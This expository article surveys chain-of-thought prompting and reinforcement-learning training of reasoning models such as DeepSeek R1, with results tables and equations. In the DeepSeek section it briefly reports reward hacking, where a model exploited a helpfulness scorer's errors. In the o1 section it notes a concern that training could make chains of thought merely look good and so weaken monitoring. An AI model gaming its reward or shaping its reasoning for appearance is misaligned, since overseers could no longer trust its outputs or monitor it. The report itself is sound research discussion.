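| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task and paired with a verifier, a second model that scores proposed answers. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and usually did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

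Worked examples helped more on problems with more steps. The largest PaLM model solved 94.1% of one-operation problems with or without worked examples, but on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, the examples raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues also used LaMDA, another Google model, to test simpler explanations of why worked examples help. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with standard examples and 14.3% with worked ones. It scored 5.4% when the examples showed only an equation before the answer, and 6.4% when they showed a row of dots as long as the equation, so extra tokens alone did not help a model that had not been trained to use them. Another variant put the working after the answer to test whether it helps merely by activating relevant knowledge, in which case its position should not matter much. LaMDA scored 6.1% on this variant.

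On arithmetic, examples written by three different authors all beat the standard prompt. The wording of the examples mattered more on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, where LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third co-author's prompt the model did it perfectly. A model's failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

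### One added sentence

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Their zero-shot prompt consists of the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues from there. The software then gives the model the question, its reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer is", and takes the answer from what the model writes next.

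A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions solved 17.7% of MultiArith problems without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Although the sentence contains no information about the task, it helped far more on GSM8K than eight solved examples without working, which reached only 15.6%. Eight examples with working reached 48.7%.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 prompt phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 77.3% with "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think", while "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%) barely changed it from the level without an added phrase. A phrase helps only if it makes the model write out steps.

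Some of the reported gains seem to come from how answers were extracted rather than from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that many replies were not in a usable form. When the researchers used a different cue to extract the answer, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. The gain on MultiArith was almost as large with the new cue.

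The sentence also did little for small models. Size alone may not have been enough, since *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no instruction tuning, gained little from worked examples. However, Kojima and colleagues found that their sentence produced a large gain in the same model, so the evidence is mixed.

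### Splitting a problem into subquestions

Worked examples helped less when the new problem was longer than the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with two kinds of prompt. The first shows the model how to break a problem into easier subquestions. Software then uses the second to ask those subquestions in order, adding each answer to the prompt before asking the next, and finishes with the original problem.

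One of their tests asks for the last letters of a list of words, joined together, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The examples covered lists of two and three words. For a longer list, the least-to-most prompt has the model extend the answer for the first few words by one letter at a time, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt has it build the whole answer from scratch. A version of GPT-3 trained on code gave these results:

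| Words in the list | Standard examples | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Using eight examples instead of two in the chain-of-thought prompt raised its score on 12-word lists to only 38.4%. Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most prompting were mistakes in joining the letters, such as leaving one out.

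The difference was larger on SCAN, where the model must translate a command into a sequence of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" means one jump and then three looks. On commands with longer action sequences than those in the training set, the same model scored 16.7% with standard examples, 16.2% with chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same translation examples, so the whole gain came from the decomposition.

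However, Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 translation examples to show what every kind of SCAN command means, and another eight examples showed how to break a long command into parts. People designed the procedure, and the model's achievement was to apply it to longer commands than it had seen. Few real problems come with such complete instructions.

### Reasoning paths that ordinary decoding misses

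In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) removed everything from the prompt except the question and a marker for the answer. They changed only how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding, the usual method in these experiments, always takes the most probable token. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which produced ten replies.

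Google's PaLM 2 generated the wrong answer, odd, under greedy decoding when asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Two of the other outputs gave the year first, 1964, and then the correct answer, even.

To pick a reply without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured how far the most probable token led the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|} \sum_{x_t \in \text{answer}} \left[ p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

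Here $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the two most probable tokens at position t. In the Cage example, Δ was above 0.94 for both replies that stated the year and at most 0.21 for those that did not. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the reply with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought 88% of the time.

On the full GSM8K test, the method raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM 2 base model from 34.8% with greedy decoding to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the instruction-tuned version. This comparison with greedy decoding is a little unfair, since the method generates ten replies. But extra samples alone don't explain the gain. Drawing ten random samples and taking the most common answer gave only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples began by answering directly. The prompts also gave no hint about how to reason.

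### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Chain-of-thought prompts can help even when every worked example in them contains invalid reasoning. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested such prompts, changing both the intermediate items that link question to answer and the wording around them, so that little valid reasoning remained to copy. The result suggests that worked examples don't teach the model how to reason, because if they did, invalid ones should do harm.

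*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K examples with newer models. ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, close to their scores with valid examples. The paper concludes that the examples mainly set the form of the output. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because both models may well have written out sound steps without any examples.

Kojima and colleagues gave their GPT-3 model worked examples of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, then asked it maths problems. On multiple-choice algebra it scored 31.9%, compared with 22.4% with no help and 39.0% with algebra examples. On MultiArith, which asks for a number, it scored 27.0%, compared with 17.7% with no help and 88.2% with arithmetic examples. Examples from the wrong subject therefore transferred fairly well when the form of the answer matched and poorly when it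 did not.

All this suggests that for school arithmetic and common facts, a prompt mostly elicits something the model learned in pretraining. It does not show that the model worked out how to reason by itself, because the training text could include many worked solutions. Developers have published little about what was in that text, as Kojima and colleagues point out.

For artificial tasks, prompts do seem to teach. Wang and Zhou found few reasoning paths among the alternative replies on complex, highly synthetic tasks, and they describe worked examples as playing a "teaching" role there, with the model imitating the procedure shown. SCAN fits this description too. Whether a prompt teaches a procedure or elicits one the model already has probably depends on how often similar tasks appear in the training text, and we can't tell which happened from an improved score alone.

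### Which tasks benefit

In early results, written steps did not seem to help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, worked examples raised the largest PaLM's accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.9% and lowered the largest GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) checked this on a larger scale, with a meta-analysis of published comparisons and new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, step-by-step and direct answers were almost equally accurate unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, though a dedicated symbolic solver did this better. These findings roughly fit the complexity results, since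 calculation needs many more dependent operations than recalling a fact.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks that people do worse at when they think in words, and found that chain-of-thought prompts also lowered the models' performance on several of them. These included recognising images, picking up statistical patterns without being told the rule, and learning categories that have exceptions.

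### What the prompts add to newer models

*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the improvement in models such as o1 and R1 to methods that grew out of chain-of-thought prompting. The minimum model size at which written reasoning steps help has also fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this to better methods and fine-tuning on chains of thought, and adds that the skill can be transferred from large models to far smaller ones.

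*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures what prompting still contributes. It tests three models with seven or eight billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral is specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model strong at reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that emphasis.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
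|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Plus "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written worked examples (best result) | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Model's own worked solutions as examples (best result) | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The sentence that raised GPT-3's score by 30 points in 2022 raised Mathstral's and Qwen2.5's by only about two, though it raised Llama's by 14. Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that already has its own way of working, which would explain why using the model's own solutions as examples lowered its score much less. They overstate the harm to Qwen2.5. Their text gives its best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, but their results include the 87.6% above. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found traditional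 worked examples largely ineffective for the open-source models of its time.

Formatting can change scores by much more than these differences. Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when it was given one example and the scoring program accepted only answers marked in the dataset's own style. Asking the model to state its final answer separately raised the score to 86.9% in the same setup.

A similar problem appears in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning. At one level of the test, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%, so prompts can still matter a great deal for a recent model. At another level, most open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points with the same prompt. With the prompt, 11 of the 13 models produced valid output in the required data format much less often, plausibly because the reasoning used up tokens they needed for the answer.

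Pushkin and colleagues argue that developers should stop using human-written examples as the standard test for models that specialise in reasoning, because the examples lower the baseline score, which understates what the model can do and makes any new method look better by comparison. Their evidence covers one set of easy problems and no models like o1 or R1. A model that writes a long chain of thought whatever the prompt probably gains even less from being told to think step by step, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

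## Training models to reason with reinforcement learning

Since 2024 developers have mostly trained models to write long chains of thought by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for one problem. The software samples tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It ignores the steps in between.
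3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the chains that succeeded become more probable.
4. The adjusted model goes on to more problems.

Nobody has to write model solutions. The developer needs only problems whose answers a program can check.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own successes

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler form of this loop. The researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. They threw out every rationale that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on the rest, and used the improved model to write the next batch. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

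This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts add no training data. For problems the model failed to solve, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had the model write a rationale that led to it. They then removed the hint before fine-tuning, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as a GPT-3 model 30 times larger fine-tuned on answers (73.0%). On two-digit addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. The absolute gain on GSM8K was small, from 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone to 10.7% with STaR. The method also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, which is older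 and smaller, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

Checking only the final answer accepts faulty reasoning whenever the answer is correct. A random guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, its rationale goes into the training set. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. RLVR has the same weakness because it also rewards a chain of thought only for its final answer.

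### Scoring each attempt against its group

STaR approximates a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers simply drop out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, also learns from the wrong ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company used it to train its reasoning models. For each question the model writes a group of G answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage:

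$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the two correct chains more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

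More generally, if a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare outcomes therefore count for more. In a group of 16 attempts, a single success gets +3.87 and a single failure gets −3.87.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, even though generating it took as much computation as any other. Very hard problems are therefore almost as useless for training as very easy ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, for example, 16 attempts will all fail in 85% of cases.

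Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that training levelled off at a higher accuracy when they left these groups out of the calculation, and also when they dropped any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts.

GRPO then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big]$$

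Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the total when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. For an answer with a positive advantage, the clip stops the total from increasing once $\rho_i$ exceeds 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so this limit applied only after an answer had become 11 times as probable. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

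Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a chain contains a mistaken step but happens to end correctly, training makes that step more probable along with the good ones. Only averaging over many attempts tends to separate the mistaken steps from the good ones.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. Guo and colleagues point out that this is especially hard for long chains of thought, where later steps may revise or contradict earlier ones. GRPO avoids the second model by using the group's mean reward as its baseline. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO did almost as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefits are that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

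### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek first tried the loop without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a prompt template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags. Programs checked mathematical answers against a reference and ran code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

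At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

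The run took about 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $202,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes the far larger cost of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining the base model.

The reward had no term for length, but R1-Zero's answers grew throughout training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. The model used more of the text to check earlier steps and try other approaches. In one algebra problem, it stops after a few lines of rearranging, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues counted uses of ten such words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found a five- to sevenfold rise. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

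The surge in "wait" may partly reflect DeepSeek's decision to allow longer answers, although Guo and colleagues present it as reasoning behaviour that emerged by itself. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The surge came at about the same time, and longer answers contain more of most words.

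The base model had also seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure allowed it to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. R1-Zero therefore shows that a reward for correct answers is enough to bring out long, self-checking chains of thought in a strong base model, but not whether the training added any new ability.

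Writing "wait" also does not mean that a model will recover from its mistakes. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off incorrect answers partway through and had models continue from there. They tested one ordinary chat model and one small reasoning model trained extensively with RLVR. For most of the incorrect answers, continuing from just the first 20% made success much less likely than starting afresh.

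They then changed the reward. A correct answer still earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but the model could also abandon an attempt and start again, for a reward roughly equal to its estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch. If that chance is 40%, restarting gives a higher expected reward whenever the current attempt has less than a 40% chance of success. This training raised the share of restarts from 0.5% to over 30% and improved accuracy more than standard RLVR did with the same amount of training compute. Standard RLVR evidently fails to develop some useful habits that the reward does not directly favour.

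### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and performed poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long chains of thought. Most began as correct R1-Zero outputs, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a more readable, conversational style.
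2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for the proportion of words in the intended language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them along with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, now also using reward models, which are neural networks trained to score how helpful and harmless an answer is.

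Scores after each stage show what that stage contributed. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's replies to those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
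| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

After training on the first set of readable examples, the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference. The later stages mainly made R1 better at following instructions and more pleasant to use. R1 remained below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered these scores, although R1-Zero's higher length limit during training may also have contributed to the gap. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores and left mathematics scores about the same.

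R1's chatty style is also partly a product decision. DeepSeek thought users would prefer a first-person voice, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and say the style mainly reflects their engineering choices, not human-like intelligence.

*Nature* published the work later in 2025.

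### Why DeepSeek did not reward individual steps

DeepSeek decided against using any neural network to score reasoning tasks, whether by step or by final answer. This ruled out process reward models, which score each step of a solution and so would seem to fix the problem of lucky answers. Guo and colleagues had found that neural scorers are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's errors. Retraining the scorer to keep up would take more computation and complicate training.

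Guo and colleagues observed reward hacking when they used a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. They therefore used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. This evidence only concerns a model that scores helpfulness, and a good scorer of mathematical steps might be harder to hack. Guo and colleagues regard tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, as an open problem for their method.

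### What OpenAI has said about o1

OpenAI's launch post for the o1 preview said that accuracy improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question, but it did not give the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. DeepSeek's results show that a fairly simple method can match o1 on some tests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. These results do not show that OpenAI used the same method.

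Two years later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whom OpenAI lists among the leaders of the o1 project, gave a little more detail in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He dates the breakthrough to mid-2023 and a research project called RLSlow, whose results were the first to convince him and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes the training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which is close to how DeepSeek explains R1-Zero. He gives no figures, and he wrote with three years of hindsight.

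Pachocki also says that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to train the chain to look good, which would have made it less useful for monitoring the model. A secondary reason was to stop other developers from using the chains for distillation.

### Copying long chains into smaller models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, which average about 5,400 tokens each. The six models, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The students learned by ordinary next-token prediction, without sampling their own answers or receiving rewards. Guo and colleagues reported that the students reasoned better than the standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

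Distillation avoids the main obstacle to running GRPO on a weak model. A small model that fails a hard problem in all 16 attempts gets no signal from reinforcement learning, but it can still learn from a chain in which the teacher solved the problem. Distillation also takes little compute. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours creating its fine-tuning data, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's training took. A developer that publishes its model's chains therefore gives competitors much of the benefit of its training, which explains OpenAI's concern.

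Far fewer examples can be enough if the student is already strong. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model they named s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Another group, Ye and colleagues, used about 800 examples for LIMO, which started from a Qwen model of the same size. Both models solved at least half of the AIME 2024 problems. (Muennighoff and colleagues also experimented with forcing s1 to think for longer.)

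Most likely, the Qwen model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and the examples taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions, since a thousand examples can hardly teach competition mathematics from scratch. Ye and colleagues also favour this explanation. Both groups selected their examples from much larger collections, so these results do not show that any thousand solutions would work.

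### What more training computation buys

R1-Zero's accuracy was still rising late in its run, which raises the question of how far such training can go. Khatri and colleagues studied this in experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

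$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$. $A$ is now the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B$ at 2, roughly the value they fitted for their own recipe, doubling the computation from $C_{mid}$ takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again takes it to 94%.

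Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the measured pass rate up to 100,000 chip-hours. Such predictions are useful because the method that does best early in training often ends up behind. Training with small batches, or with a shorter limit on the chain of thought, gave better results at first but levelled off lower. The better final results with a longer limit are consistent with the jump in R1-Zero's accuracy after DeepSeek doubled that model's limit.

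The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, far more than the two-point margin of error. Many other well-known refinements mostly changed how quickly training approached the ceiling. The split of computation between more problems and more attempts per problem made little difference at moderate batch sizes. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) later studied how best to spend computation on sampling.

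A better starting model helped more than most changes to the recipe. A larger Llama 4 model overtook the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation, and its performance ceiling was much higher. The formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so a plateau in one run does not mean that reinforcement learning in general has reached its limit. Developers have also been able to use more computation. Khatri and colleagues report that the computation for this stage grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, and R1-Zero's could have grown about 27-fold before it equalled that of pretraining.

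These curves are less informative about performance on unfamiliar problems, because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In the longest runs, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose along with the pass rate on the held-out problems. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while that pass rate was still rising.

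## Limits of the training reward: new abilities and tasks without checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reinforces a correct answer only after the model has produced it and a program has verified it. Some researchers therefore doubt that this training gives a model any ability its base model lacked. Programs also cannot verify most kinds of work, such as essays, research plans and legal advice, so developers need other rewards for that work.

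### How a base model can overtake its trained version

The dispute about new abilities turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one of them in 30% of attempts and the other in 5%. After training, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and the harder one never. A model that solves a problem with chance p per attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts. Averaging over the two problems gives these scores:

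| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better when only one answer is wanted. With five or more attempts, the base model does better, because the trained model solves at most one problem out of two however many attempts it gets.

"Never" is an idealisation, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that training therefore does not make a solution strictly possible or impossible. If the trained model kept a 0.5% chance on the harder problem, it would score 0.64 with 64 attempts and nearly 1 with a thousand. The dispute is about which solutions a model can reach in a practical number of attempts.

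Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of reversal in real models. They compared open base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and tasks with pictures. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions with a lot of physics, the largest base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

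They also followed a single training run. They trained a Qwen2.5 base model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, using GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
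| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in first-attempt accuracy on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while accuracy at 256 attempts fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, first-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and accuracy at 256 attempts fell by 4.4. First-attempt accuracy on the 2,000 training problems rose by 16 points over those same 300 steps, so the model was increasingly fitting those particular problems. This overfitting may explain some of the drop at 256 attempts, in which case a larger and more varied problem set would reduce the drop.

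The reversal is also less universal than Yue and colleagues suggest. They trained the same base model with six different algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six resulting models scored slightly above the base model on the test problems, and all six did on a sample from MATH. The base model might still overtake these models with more attempts, but the results don't show this.

Yue and colleagues' evidence on individual problems is more direct. The seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that its starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found it about as high as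 for the base model's own most likely answers. They took this as evidence that the reasoning was already in the base model, although they checked only two problems this way.

The trained model did worse than the base model at large k partly because its output was less varied. Sampling from it more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, improved its results at large k slightly, but they were still worse than the base model's.

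### Why training can lose problems it used to solve

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups problems by how well the base model does on them before training. It traces the losses to problems near the boundary, which the base model solves only occasionally. Training can commit the model to an approach that usually fails on these problems, so that repeated sampling no longer finds the occasional success. Problems far beyond the base model's ability don't add to the losses, because the base model already fails to solve them.

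Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, has a mathematical account of how this could happen. It treats a model as choosing at random from a fixed list of solution methods, which it uses across all problems. Training changes how often the model uses each method:

$$w_{\tau,j} \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

Here $w_{0,j}$ is how often the base model uses method j, $f_j$ is that method's success rate averaged over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training.

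Suppose a model uses methods A and B equally often. A solves problem 1 in 80% of attempts and never solves problem 2. B solves problem 2 in 20% of attempts and never solves problem 1. Averaged over the two problems, the success rate is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. With τ at 10, the formula makes the model use A about 95% of the time. Its success on problem 1 rises from 40% to 76%, and its success on problem 2 falls from 10% to just under 1%. The model uses B less because A succeeds more often overall and the two probabilities have to add up to one, even though the reward never penalised B for its work on problem 2.

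Liu proves that if each method is the only way to solve at least one problem, any training that raises average first-attempt accuracy must make the model worse at something. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by methods with below-average success rates, the base model must overtake the trained one when both get enough attempts at each problem.

Both conditions matter. For example, two specialist methods might each always solve their own problem, solve the other's in 90% of attempts, and solve a third problem half the time. A generalist method might solve the first two problems in 96% of attempts and the third always. Moving probability from the specialists to the generalist, in the right proportions, then improves success on the second and third problems without reducing it on the first. Liu also shows that the reversal cannot occur in this model if each problem has its own set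 of probabilities, so the loss comes from sharing methods between problems.

Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the proof does not establish this for real models. It uses a model with a fixed list of methods and a fixed success rate for each method on each problem. This model cannot discover a method or get better at carrying one out, and the dispute is about whether RLVR can produce those changes. The theorem plausibly explains how RLVR narrows a model's range, but it does not show whether RLVR also widens it.

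Another difficulty is that GRPO provides no training signal on problems the model has never solved, because every attempt in the group fails. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with systems that learned Go or Atari games from scratch and kept finding new strategies. There are far more possible texts than moves in a game, so a language model depends on pretraining to produce anything sensible, and most departures from what it learned there are nonsense that earns no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum ordered by difficulty can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is reasonable, since progress on easier problems might raise the chance of success on harder ones until some attempts succeed.

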